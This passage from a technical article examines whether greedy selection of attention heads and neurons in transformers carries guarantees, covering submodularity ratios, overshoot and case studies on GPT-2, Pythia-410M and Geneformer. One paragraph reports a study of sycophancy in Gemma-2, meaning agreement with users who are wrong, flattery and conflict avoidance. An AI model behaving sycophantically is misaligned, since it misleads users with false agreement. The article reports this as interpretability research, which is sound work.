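Temperature and dew point, from the earlier rain example, are like the first row, because they rise and fall together but their difference predicts rain. Two thermometers in the same garden are like the second row. Strong correlation makes complements possible, but whether they occur depends on what the researcher wants to predict.

The eigenvalue therefore often gives too low a guarantee. Das and Kempe computed γ exactly on small datasets, choosing up to eight variables from at most 29. In predicting house prices and life expectancy, γ was usually several times larger than the smallest eigenvalue but still below 0.4, so greedy was guaranteed less than about 33% of the best possible score. It found the best set or one nearly as good. When they left out sets with small joint gains, as described above, γ rose to 0.8 or more, which guarantees at least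 55%. Much of the gap between the guarantee and greedy's results came from sets whose joint gains were too small to matter.

Elenberg and colleagues extended the result beyond linear regression. Let l(β) measure how well a model with coefficients β fits the data, and let f(S) be the best fit when only the coefficients in S may differ from zero, minus the fit with all coefficients at zero. If, among coefficient vectors with few non-zero entries, l curves downwards everywhere by at least m (restricted strong concavity) and at most M (restricted smoothness), then γ ≥ m/M. The title of their paper refers to convexity because it treats −l as a loss to minimise.

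The proof compares two estimates. It starts from the best fit that uses only L, where g_j denotes the slope of l with respect to the coefficient of a new variable j.

1. Since l curves down by at least m, adding all of R can gain at most the sum of the g_j², divided by 2m.
2. Since l curves down by at most M, adding j alone gains at least g_j²/(2M).

Summing the second estimate over R and dividing by the first gives m/M as a lower bound on γ. If the most curved direction is twice as curved as the flattest, γ is at least 0.5, and greedy selection is guaranteed at least 39% of the best possible score.

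### Do the scores of a frozen transformer have this structure?

These results give no guarantee for ablation scores, because an ablation experiment does not refit anything. In regression, the researcher fits new coefficients for every set of variables. An extra variable can always get a coefficient of zero, so the score is monotone. In a frozen transformer, a head is either on or off, so its coefficient is fixed at 1 or 0. In the earlier example of overshoot, adding a third head lowered the score. If the researcher could rescale the heads, she could make all three add up to exactly 1, and adding the third would not lower the score.

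Rescaling would not solve the problem of complements. Suppose she multiplies the outputs of heads a and b by β_a and β_b, both between 0 and 1, and the behaviour equals β_a · β_b. From zero, raising either coefficient alone has no effect, but raising both together increases the score at an accelerating rate. The function is therefore not concave, so no positive m exists, and γ is 0 even with refitting.

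There is reason to doubt that the condition holds in the IOI circuit, because the name movers depend on the signal from the S-inhibition heads. γ could still be positive for a particular network and set of prompts, provided that every component contributes something without its partners, but proving it would require a different argument. Researchers have such a proof for one method of pruning neurons, which uses a specially designed score.

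The guarantee also depends on the scale used to measure the score. Bian and colleagues discuss a score that is supermodular although its logarithm is submodular. Taking logarithms doesn't change which of two sets scores higher, so greedy picks the same components on either scale, and the best set is also the same. But a set guaranteed to reach 63% of the best logarithm may reach less than 63% of the best score. Likewise, we can infer little about the share of the probability a circuit recovers from a bound measured in logits.

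### Measuring γ

Measuring γ exactly, the alternative to proving a lower bound, is impractical for 144 heads. Each head can be in L, in R or in neither, which makes 3^144 combinations, about 5 × 10^68. Restricting L to greedy's own intermediate sets is enough for the theorem, and Bian and colleagues did this in their experiments because the full calculation took too long. Their exact comparisons used at most 14 items. With a budget of ten heads out of 144, even the restricted version involves hundreds of trillions of sets at each step.

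There is no general shortcut for computing the submodularity ratio, γ. *Greed is Still Good* describes two scores with different ratios that an algorithm can't tell apart until it happens to test one secret set. *Sum of Squares Submodularity* (2025) notes that computing γ is NP-hard and proposes a way to calculate guaranteed lower bounds on it using semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation. The method works with a polynomial that represents the score, which could have 2^144 coefficients for an arbitrary score on 144 heads. Finding them all would mean testing every subset.

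Researchers therefore compute the ratio for a sample of sets and report the smallest value. Since γ is the minimum over all relevant sets, this value is an upper bound on γ if the gains are exact. A small value shows that γ is small, but a large one may only mean that the sample missed the worst sets. If a network has a single AND pair among its 144 heads, a sample of 200 random pairs has only about a 2% chance of including it. *Streaming Weak Submodularity* (2017), which applies this theory to explaining an image classifier, adds that a single element can change γ drastically.

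*The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), a study of how to choose medical tests, samples 200 pairs of sets on data from 300 patients and rightly calls the smallest ratio "not a certificate". A deliberate search for complements is more informative than random sampling, and in this study it found a ratio of about 0.76 for troponin and cortisol tests in patients who already had results for blood culture and fibrinogen.

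Measurement noise also makes γ harder to estimate. When the joint gain is close to zero, a small error in it can change the ratio greatly, and taking the minimum selects the most extreme errors. The sampled minimum may therefore fall below the true γ as well as above it.

An overestimate of γ matters most when a researcher uses it to judge a set she has already found. The bound that she can compute after a run becomes

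f(O) ≤ f(S) + (1/γ) · (the sum of the k largest marginal gains with respect to S).

In the earlier invented example, 26 heads scored 3.0 and no other head would have added more than 0.01.

| γ | Upper bound on the best score | Share that the chosen set is sure to have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.26 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 5.60 | 54% |
| 0 | None | None |

If the true γ is 0.1 but she estimates it as 1 from a sample, she would claim a guarantee of 92% when she can be sure of only 54%. If the sample contains a ratio of 0, she has no bound to report.

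In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) rely on a sampled ratio in this way, although they select pieces of a prompt instead of components of a model. They collect short instructions that change a model's behaviour, add them greedily to a prompt, and estimate how far the result is from the best prompt. They acknowledge that their score is neither monotone nor submodular. Their sampled γ is about 1, so they conclude that their estimates of the gap are nearly as tight as they would be for a submodular score. They also state the assumption that the sampled ratio can stand in for the true one, although sampling can overstate the true ratio and cannot understate it.

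Even a γ of exactly 1 would not be enough for the guarantee to hold here, because the bound also requires monotonicity. The estimate of γ may also be too high, because the pool excludes any instruction whose average effect across a range of prompts is zero or negative. An instruction that helps only alongside one rare partner could easily fail this test, and the pair would then be lost before γ was measured. The estimate is still useful evidence that strong complements are uncommon among the remaining instructions.

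### Other ways to relax submodularity

Some definitions of "roughly submodular" cope better with small violations. Bian and colleagues describe one from 2008 that allows a component's gain to rise by at most a fixed amount ε as the set grows. For a monotone score, greedy then gets at least

(1 − 1/e) · f(O) − kε.

With a budget of ten, the AND pair worth 0.001 logits, which reduced γ to 0, lowers this guarantee by only 0.01 logits. An AND pair worth 1 logit would make ε at least 1 and lower the guarantee by at least 10 logits, which makes it useless if the whole behaviour is worth 3 or 4 logits. The researcher also has to know ε, which is a maximum over all sets and as hard to certify as γ.

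Another definition, from work on noisy measurements, requires the score to stay within a fixed percentage of some exactly submodular function. This suits a researcher who has reason to believe the true score is submodular and only her measurements are inexact. The definition excludes a perfect AND pair. If both components score exactly 0 alone, the submodular function must also be 0 for each of them, so it can't be positive for the pair, whatever percentage she allows.

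*Greed is Still Good* covers scores that are the sum of a submodular part and a supermodular part, which avoids having to compute a minimum over all sets. For 144 heads, computing the supermodular curvature κ takes only 289 evaluations of the supermodular part. But the researcher has to know the two parts separately, and ablating heads measures only their sum.

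## Do scores measured in real models meet the conditions?

Where researchers have measured scores for attention heads closely enough to check, the scores have violated both conditions of the greedy theorem. Adding a head sometimes lowers the score, and some heads help more once others have been added. Still, in one study that used small pools of heads, greedy selection scored within 0.043 of the best possible choice, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

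### Heads that carry gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used greedy selection to find the heads that carry gender bias in several sizes of GPT-2. For one prompt, "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", they compared the probability of "was caring", which suits the nurse, with that of "was screaming", which suits the farmer. They then replaced the attention weights of a set of heads with the weights those heads would have if the prompt ended in "he". The set's score was the relative change in the ratio of the two probabilities.

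In GPT-2 small, patching ten heads had as much effect as patching all 144, and the first six heads that greedy selection picked were all in layers 4 and 5. In each of the four smaller versions of the model, patching 6% to 8% of the heads was enough to match the effect of patching them all. On a second collection of sentences, 4% to 5% was enough.

Many of the other heads reduce the effect. Vig and colleagues call their score "clearly non-monotonic" and say it does not strictly have diminishing returns, though it behaves much like a submodular score. They knew of random greedy but preferred plain greedy because its results are easier to interpret. Without diminishing returns, neither method had a guarantee here. Nobody can search all sets of ten among 144 heads, so we don't know how close their ten heads come to the best ten.

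They also compared the joint effect of patching all heads with the sum of the heads' individual effects. Across the versions of GPT-2, the two differed by 0.7% to 11.3%, so the heads seem to work mostly independently. But this checks only the full set of heads, and interactions within it can cancel. Suppose four heads each have an effect of 0.1. Patching a and b together adds an extra 0.1 to the sum of their effects, while patching c and d together subtracts 0.1 from theirs. The joint effect of all four is 0.4, the same as the sum of their individual effects, although the score is neither submodular nor supermodular.

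The result for neurons was very different. With prompts such as "The nurse said that", the individual effects of the neurons in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, but patching all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons combine synergistically.

Much of this gap may come from the scale, because relative changes in a ratio multiply. If ten neurons each raise the ratio by half, their individual effects sum to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by 1.5^10, an effect of about 57. In logits, each of these neurons would add the same amount whether or not the others were patched. The natural logarithm of 1 plus the joint effect roughly converts it to the logit scale, though only approximately because the published figures are averages over many prompts. The individual effects can be summed without conversion, since a small relative change is nearly equal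 to its logarithm. For GPT-2 small, the converted joint effect is 4.7, close to the sum of 4.0. It is 4.6 against a sum of 2.1 for GPT-2 large, and 4.9 against 6.8 for the smallest version. On a logit scale, the neurons might therefore be complements in GPT-2 large and substitutes in the smallest version.

### Every subset of eight heads in Pythia-410M

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* reports a much more direct test on Pythia-410M, a small open language model with 384 attention heads. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, each either B or C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request to choose "various" or "successful". Neither word is correct. The behaviour to explain is the change in the logit difference between the two words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. The symbols appear in four orders: Bs first (FRONT), Cs first (BACK), alternating (INTERLEAVE) and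 shuffled (RANDOM).

Two tests score each set of heads. The removal test sets the heads' outputs to zero and measures how much of the change disappears. The recovery test replaces their outputs with average values from the other count of Bs and measures how closely this reproduces the change, in both directions. Each score is at most 1 and penalises overshoot, like the score 1 − |1 − x| discussed earlier. Greedy search maximises the average of the two scores.

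The study also proves a greedy guarantee, but for a different score, the "raw utility", which adds up the signed effects of removal and recovery without dividing by the size of the change or penalising overshoot. The guarantee is Das and Kempe's, so it requires the raw utility to be monotone and γ to be positive. In the earlier overshoot example, where three heads each contribute 0.6, the third head would raise the raw utility by as much as the first but lower the score that the search maximises. The study states that its theorem does not cover the search it ran. It measured the score with the penalty, so its results do not show whether the raw utility meets the conditions.

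To check the conditions, the researchers first narrowed the 384 heads to the 192 with the largest estimated direct contributions to the change, then to the 48 of these that scored highest individually. For each ordering, they formed two pools of eight heads, one from the top of the ranking and one at random from the 48. They then scored all 256 subsets of each pool. Adding each of the eight heads to each of the 128 subsets of the other seven gives 1,024 marginal gains per pool.

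| Ordering | Heads selected in a separate run | Negative gains | Lowest ratio | Greedy's largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT | 1 | 31% | −5.8 | 0.021 |
| INTERLEAVE | 3 | 28% | −4.9 | 0.027 |
| RANDOM | about 7 | 22% | −3.9 | 0.035 |
| BACK | 12 | 17% | −2.6 | 0.043 |

The lowest ratio is the smallest value of the ratio that defines γ, which is the sum of individual gains divided by the joint gain. Some gains and some ratios are negative, so the score fails both conditions in all four orderings. The last column gives the largest difference between greedy and the best subset of at most k heads, over both pools and all budgets from one to eight. Greedy came close to the best subset every time. This comparison uses the same data on which greedy chose its heads, so it measures how well greedy searched, not how well the chosen heads would do on new prompts.

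Adding a head hurts more often in orderings that need fewer heads. Overshoot would produce this pattern, because when one or two heads in a pool can account for the whole change, many subsets already reach the target. Four orderings are too few to be sure. FRONT also has the smallest change to explain, at 0.24 logits compared with 1.7 to 3.2 for the others, and dividing by such a small change magnifies small errors.

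Overshoot can also make the ratio strongly negative without any interaction inside the network. Suppose a set already recovers x = 0.9 of the change and, regardless of what else is in the set, head a adds 0.5 to x and head b subtracts 0.4.

| Heads added | x | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| a | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| a and b | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.1 |

The ratio is −0.7/0.1 = −7, lower than any the study found, even though the effects of a and b on x are additive. We can therefore conclude from the measured ratios that the guarantee doesn't apply, but not that the heads are strong complements.

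Other data from the same study suggest that the effects of these heads are fairly close to additive. The researchers sampled 500 sets of heads for each ordering and added up each set's estimated direct contributions. The sums correlated with the effects of ablating the sets (0.84 to 0.92) and of patching them (0.76 to 0.88). Even with a high correlation over random sets, the sum can be far from the actual effect for particular sets.

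### Complements and substitutes among ten IOI heads

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* studies ten heads from the IOI circuit, using the logit difference as the score, with no penalty for overshoot. The other 134 heads of GPT-2 small keep running. For each pair of heads, the study computes the interaction in all 256 contexts that the other eight heads can form. It records the largest positive interaction as the pair's "synergy" and the size of the largest negative one as its "redundancy". Because the score measures what remains when the chosen heads are intact, synergy here means that the heads are complements and redundancy means that they are substitutes.

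| Pairs | Number of pairs | Strongest complement effect (mean) | Strongest substitute effect (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction with S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction with previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token with S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token with induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

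If the score were submodular, every complement effect would be zero. Only the last pair, heads 3.0 and 5.5, has a complement effect of zero. These two heads signal the repeated name by different routes, so it makes sense that either can replace the other. Induction and S-inhibition heads, which follow one another in the circuit, are almost pure complements.

Pairs of name movers are complements in some contexts and substitutes in others. The study describes pairs with the same role as dominated by redundancy, but in its averages the complement effect is larger for both kinds of same-role pair. The values in both columns are probably somewhat too high, because the largest of 256 noisy measurements tends to be one that noise has raised.

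The score is not monotone over the same 1,024 subsets. The next table gives the marginal gains, in logits, of six of the heads.

| Head | Role | Gain when the other nine are ablated | Lowest gain in any context | Highest gain in any context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.44 |
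| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |

Four of the ten heads lower the logit difference in at least one context. Head 9.6 lowers it the most, by 1.21 in its worst context. The study attributes this to backup behaviour, but a simple OR relation cannot fully explain it, because that would reduce the head's gain only to zero.

Researchers would miss heads 4.11, 9.9 and 10.0 if they restored each head only on its own. None of them helps when the other nine heads are ablated, yet each adds between 0.44 and 0.78 logits in its best context. Top-k selection would rank these three last of the ten. Forward greedy selection has a better chance of finding them, because it remeasures every remaining head after each addition.

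Greedy selection also avoids the worst problem described earlier, a chain in which no head has any gain until all the others are present. The four S-inhibition heads, the induction head and the duplicate-token head all have positive gains at the start. This is probably because the other 134 heads include working backup name movers, which can turn the S-inhibition heads' signal into an answer. The gains might have been much smaller if the researchers had ablated all 144 heads at the start.

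### Finding substitutes that single ablations miss

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes measuring each head twice to find backup heads. A researcher starts by supplying a primary set of heads that she already knows are important.

1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the primary set, then also ablate each candidate, and measure how much the output changes as a result of this second ablation.
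3. Subtract the first change from the second and rank the candidates by the difference.

A backup scores high because its effect grows when the primary heads are removed. A head that is always important or never important scores near zero. The method measures changes across the whole next-token distribution, giving more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability, so it requires no correct-answer labels. For the IOI circuit, the primary set is the three name movers and the candidates are the other 141 heads. This takes 284 evaluations, two for the reference outputs and two for each candidate.

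The method can also find backups that a test of all pairs would miss. The change in a candidate's effect on the logits exactly equals the sum of its interactions with every non-empty subset of the primary set. With three name movers, there are seven interactions: three with single name movers, three with pairs and one with all three. A head that does nothing until all three name movers are gone has only the last of these, but it still scores high.

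The researchers tested how well different rankings found the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues identified. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient-based ranking in the intact model | 0.67 |
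| Best ranking that uses only the model without the name movers | 0.77 |
| Growth of the effect when the name movers are removed | 0.94 |

Because only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, even a ranking with an AUC of 0.94 places some heads that are not backups near the top. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.56 for the new method and about 0.10 for the best gradient-based ranking in the intact model.

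Disturbing the network by a similar amount elsewhere does not reveal the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose 16 that resembled the name movers in depth, in damage to the behaviour and in overall change to the output. Using these as the primary set gave an average AUC of 0.40. The recovered heads also compensate for the loss of the name movers. Holding these heads at their normal outputs after removing the name movers sharply reduces the logit difference.

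The test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating the name movers and looking at which heads took over. A score designed to resemble that procedure does even better, with an AUC of 0.97. Eight models outside the GPT-2 family provide more independent evidence. In these models, adding the heads that the method selected made circuits more complete than adding the same number of random heads. The method still needs someone to supply the right primary set, so it can extend a circuit but cannot find one from scratch.

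In the same experiments, the substitution is strong enough that ablating the three name movers together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. On the damage score, the ratio for these eleven heads is 1/1.9, or about 0.53, so γ can't be higher than that for any budget of at least eleven. Even if the damage score were monotone, the theorem could guarantee greedy no more than about 41% of the largest possible damage.

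### "Redundancy" can mean opposite things

Researchers often call components redundant when their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their individual effects. Such components can replace one another if the effect is measured by the sufficiency score, but they are complements if it is measured by the damage score, because the two scores are mirror images.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of individual cells. He used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many separate features, and picked eight groups of three features. Seven of the groups each came from a single biological process, such as cell division. He ablated the features in each group in every combination and measured how features in a later layer changed. Among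 5,000 cases with a noticeable effect, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the individual effects in 4,703 (94.1%), about equal in 290 and larger in seven.

Kendiukhov concludes that each feature carries a redundant copy of the same information and that the model has no logic gates that need several of the features at once. The measurements support the opposite conclusion. If the features were redundant copies, the effect of ablating them together would be larger than the sum of their separate effects. If a later feature needed all three, ablating any one would do the full damage, so the joint effect would be a third of the sum.

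| Relation between the features | Joint damage divided by summed damage, two features | The same, three features |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect complements (AND) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Measured average | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect substitutes (OR) | No upper limit | No upper limit |

The measured values lie between independence and perfect complements. If the features in a group had equal effects, the first ablation would do one unit of damage, the second would add about 0.5 and the third about 0.3. The damage score therefore shows diminishing returns, so forward greedy selection would suit these features if the goal were to disrupt the later layer. Saturation may also explain part of the pattern, because once two ablations have silenced a later feature, a third cannot reduce it further.

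The 94.1% is weaker evidence than it looks because all 5,000 cases come from the same eight groups, while the layer's 4,065 active features can form about 11 billion groups of three.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied how Google's Gemma-2 represents sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. They distinguished three forms: warm agreement, flattery and conflict avoidance. For each form, they found eight directions in the residual stream that capture how activations for that form differ from neutral ones. They use the word "redundancy" for substitutes.

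Adding these directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for flattery, 86% for warm agreement and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing them from a sycophantic run changed the behaviour by less than 7%. At least for flattery and warm agreement, the directions are nearly sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary, as in an OR relation. However, the removal covered only one layer and the last token, so information at earlier positions could have restored the behaviour in later layers. The directions also lie in a shared stream and do not correspond to particular heads.

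"Synergy" can be ambiguous too. In the neuron experiments by Vig and colleagues, patching all neurons shifted the model from "she" to "he" far more than expected from the individual effects. On the scale they used, the neurons are complements for producing the new answer, but they are also substitutes for keeping the old one, because the model mostly still answers "she" as long as some neurons remain unpatched.

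| Source | Measurement | Joint effect compared with the sum | Word in the source | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* | Behaviour that remains with only the chosen heads of the ten intact | Smaller | Redundancy | Substitutes |
| *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* | The same | Larger | Synergy | Complements |
| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | Damage from ablation | Larger | Self-repair | Substitutes |
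| Kendiukhov | Damage from ablation | Smaller | Redundancy | Complements |
| Vig and colleagues, neurons | Shift towards the new answer | Larger | Synergy | Complements for the new answer |

### Why greedy can do well although its theorem does not apply

The theorem's conditions are sufficient for a good result but not necessary, and a violation harms the result only if it leads greedy to a worse choice. The conditions must hold for every set that could matter, but one run of greedy passes through only a few sets. In Pythia-410M, up to 31% of the gains were negative, but greedy never has to add a head with a negative gain.

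Scores that are nearly additive are easy for greedy, even if they are neither monotone nor submodular. Suppose that each head e has a fixed value m(e), and that for every set of up to k heads, f(S) differs from the sum of its members' values by at most ε. If greedy picks e when it could have picked o, then

f(S ∪ {e}) ≥ f(S ∪ {o}).

Replacing each side with the sum of the fixed values changes it by at most ε, so m(e) ≥ m(o) − 2ε. Each pick therefore loses at most 2ε compared with picking the most valuable remaining head. Over k picks the loss is at most 2kε, and converting the totals back to f adds at most 2ε. The greedy set therefore scores within 2(k + 1)ε of the best set of exactly k heads, a gap of at most 0.05 when ε = 0.005 and k = 4.

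Near-additivity would also explain why simpler selection does almost as well as greedy in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, though nobody has measured ε for a whole model. The study compared greedy's eight heads with the eight that had the largest estimated direct contributions, a ranking that ignores interactions. Greedy scored higher by 0.006 to 0.039, depending on the ordering. Only the shuffled ordering has enough distinct prompts for a confidence interval, which runs from 0.015 to 0.065, so accounting for interactions seems to help slightly there.

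The overshoot penalty makes the score far from additive, but it causes little loss if the heads' effects on x are additive and some of them are small. Suppose greedy stops at x = 1 − g because no remaining head would improve the score 1 − |1 − x|. Every remaining head with a positive effect must then have an effect of at least 2g, because a smaller one would bring x closer to 1. If one of these heads has an effect of 0.06, g is at most 0.03, so greedy's score is within 0.03 of the maximum even though adding almost any remaining head would lower it.

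One dominant head also limits how far greedy selection can fall short of the best set. In the main experiment with the FRONT ordering, a single head scored 0.91 on removal and 0.97 on recovery, for an average of 0.94. Since no set can score more than 1, greedy selection can end at most 0.06 below the best set, however poor its later choices, provided that it stops when no gain is positive.

### What small pools leave open

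All of these explanations depend on each head in the pool having a visible effect on its own, which is likely given how researchers form pools. In Pythia-410M, both rounds of screening ranked heads individually, so a head that works only with a partner would probably fail at least one round. Even the eight "random" heads came from the 48 that passed. If two heads that work only together were worth 0.4 as a pair and screening left them out, greedy would miss that 0.4 in the model as a whole, but the comparison within each pool would still show the same small shortfall.

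The two pools for one ordering also cover very few pairs of heads. Each pool has eight heads, which form 28 pairs, so together the pools include at most 56 of the 73,536 pairs among the model's 384 heads.

A small pool also makes it easier for greedy selection to find the best set. With a budget of one, it finds the best head by definition. With a budget of two, there are only 28 pairs, and greedy selection misses the best pair only if that pair doesn't include the best single head or if several pairs tie. With 384 heads, the best set can exclude the early picks in many more ways.

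Finally, every measurement within a pool depends on the heads outside it, which stay active in both exhaustive studies. These outside heads can supply missing partners, which hides complements, or compensate for ablated heads, which hides the importance of the heads in the pool. Neither effect is present at first in a search that starts with the entire network ablated, so we cannot use gains measured in a pool to predict what that search would find.

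A network with few enough heads would avoid most of these problems. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a transformer with 16 attention heads that recognises the decay of top quarks in particle collisions. They combined single-head ablation with path patching and found a circuit of six heads that retains 97.3% of the full model's AUC. The circuit ranked at the 96th percentile among randomly chosen sets of six heads, so about one random set in 25 did at least as well.

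This network has 8,008 sets of six heads. If the sample was representative, about 320 of them match or beat the chosen circuit, even though that circuit recovers almost all of the model's performance. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a search has found the best set. The network has only 65,536 subsets of heads, so researchers could score all of them without first screening out any heads, and compare the greedy choice with the best set at every size.

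## Can the score be designed so that the guarantee holds?

If a researcher cannot prove that her score is monotone and submodular, she can optimise a substitute that provably has both properties. Greedy's guarantee then holds, but only for the substitute. How much she can conclude about the network from that guarantee depends on how closely the substitute tracks the behaviour she wanted to explain.

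### Adding up individual effects

The simplest substitute is a sum. Edge attribution patching estimates an effect a(e) for every edge e, and adding up the estimates gives each set a score:

A(S) = sum of a(e) over all e in S.

This score is modular, so top-k selection finds the best set of size k exactly, and the whole search consists of sorting a list.

The result holds only if the sole constraint is a limit on the number of components. Suppose instead that the total size of the chosen components may not exceed 10. An MLP layer of size 10 has an effect of 9, and a head of size 1 has an effect of 2. Ranking by effect per unit of size picks the head first, which leaves no room for the MLP layer, so the total effect is 2 instead of 9. If there are ten such heads, ranking by effect alone picks the MLP layer, for a total of 9, when the heads would give 20. Maximising a sum under a limit on total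 size is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

A more serious weakness is that the sum ignores interactions. El Halabi, Srinivas and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization*, make this criticism of methods that remove neurons according to individual importance scores. It matters little if the sum is close to the real score. Suppose A(S) differs from the real score f(S) by at most ε for every set of size k. Let T be the top-k set and O the set of size k with the highest real score. Then

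f(T) ≥ A(T) − ε ≥ A(O) − ε ≥ f(O) − 2ε.

The top-k set is within 2ε of the best. This is tighter than the 2(k + 1)ε bound derived earlier for greedy on nearly additive scores, because errors don't build up from one pick to the next. But a single OR pair can make ε large, because with the damage score, the sum for the whole pair is 0.

### Crediting each prompt up to a cap

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, uses a score that allows for overlap. The researcher steers a model's output towards a target by adding vectors to a few of the model's internal activations while it runs. A candidate is a place in the network, such as one head's output at one token position, together with a direction in which to push the activation there.

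Let q_j be the change that prompt j needs, for example in its logit difference, and let g_jv be the effect of candidate v on that prompt, estimated from gradients. The candidate's credit is the share of the needed change that it supplies, restricted to the range from 0 to 1:

a_jv = min(1, max(0, g_jv / q_j)).

(Zhang adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The coverage of a set S is then

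C(S) = sum over all prompts j of w_j · min(1, sum of a_jv over all v in S),

where the weights w_j are not negative.

On any one prompt, a new candidate adds its own credit or the room left below the cap, whichever is smaller. That room can only shrink as the set grows, so the gain from adding the candidate never rises. Summing the gains across prompts with non-negative weights preserves this property. Zhang's proof uses a more general fact, that a concave, non-decreasing function of a sum of non-negative terms is monotone and submodular. Since C(∅) = 0, greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

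Negative effects kept the saturating score min(x, 1) from being submodular, and Zhang's score avoids this by counting them as zero. As a result, coverage can be high even when the selected components would change nothing together. Suppose two prompts each need a change of +2. Candidate u moves the first by +2 and the second by −2, and candidate v does the opposite. Each candidate fully covers one prompt, so with weights of 1 the pair reaches the maximum coverage of 2. By the same gradient estimates, however, the pair has no net effect on either prompt. Adjusting the strengths of u and v doesn't help, because every combination moves the two prompts by equal and opposite amounts.

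Pairs like this can easily arise because Zhang's formal procedure lists every direction twice, once with each sign, so u and v could be the same direction with opposite signs. A rule against selecting both would prevent this, but Zhang notes that the guarantee does not automatically hold under rules that exclude candidates. It also does not automatically hold with early stopping or when candidates have different costs. High coverage does not guarantee that the behaviour will change when the researcher fits the strengths and runs the actual model.

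Zhang compared five ways of choosing up to eight candidates. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the 576 candidates were 144 heads at each of four token positions. For multiple-choice questions in Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, the candidates were 108 larger parts. The table gives the average distance from the target after the intervention, divided by the distance before it. A value of 0 means the intervention hit the target, and 1 means it was no better than leaving the model alone.

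| Selection method | IOI | Humanities questions | STEM questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy on the actual model | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Fitting the remaining error step by step | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Coverage | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Top-k | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.75 | 1.21 | 1.17 |

Greedy selection on the actual model, which has no guarantee, came closest to the target in all three tests, although it needed to run the model more times. Coverage came second on the question sets but did worse than top-k on IOI. These results all come from the prompts that Zhang used for fitting. Each question set had only three runs, and the coverage result for humanities varied widely between them.

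On new questions, the choice between coverage and top-k hardly mattered. In one experiment, Zhang kept the selected heads fixed and adjusted only the overall strength to try to bring the output to a requested value. When the directions came from comparing each test question with a contrasting version of it, coverage reached 46 of 48 requested values in humanities and top-k reached 45. With directions averaged over the training questions, each reached only 8.

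The coverage formula also has no term for side effects. Zhang measured them as the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the intervention on 32 separate prompts. For the humanities interventions, the average ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 across the selection methods, compared with a tolerance of 0.001.

### Rebuilding the next layer's input

El Halabi and colleagues designed a score for removing neurons so that a network runs more cheaply. It is not exactly submodular, but it has a provable γ. Suppose we run n inputs through the network and record one layer's activations in a table A, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. If W holds the weights leading to the next layer, then AW is what the next layer receives. Keeping only the neurons in S leaves the columns A_S, for which we may choose new weights W̃. The score is

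F(S) = ‖AW‖² − (the minimum over W̃ of ‖AW − A_S W̃‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the size of the whole signal and the second is the part that the kept neurons cannot reproduce, so F(S) is the part they can.

F is a sum of linear regression scores, one for each neuron in the next layer, so it is monotone and the results of Das and Kempe carry over. For greedy with a budget of k, γ is at least

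(smallest ‖Az‖² with at most 2k non-zero entries in z) / (largest ‖Az‖² with at most k + 1 non-zero entries in z),

where z ranges over vectors of length 1. This bound is positive if, among any 2k neurons, none has activations that are an exact linear combination of the others'. El Halabi and colleagues expect this to hold when there are more inputs than neurons, and they confirmed it in their experiments. Computing the bound is NP-hard, though, so a researcher can know that greedy is guaranteed some positive share of the best score without knowing how large a share.

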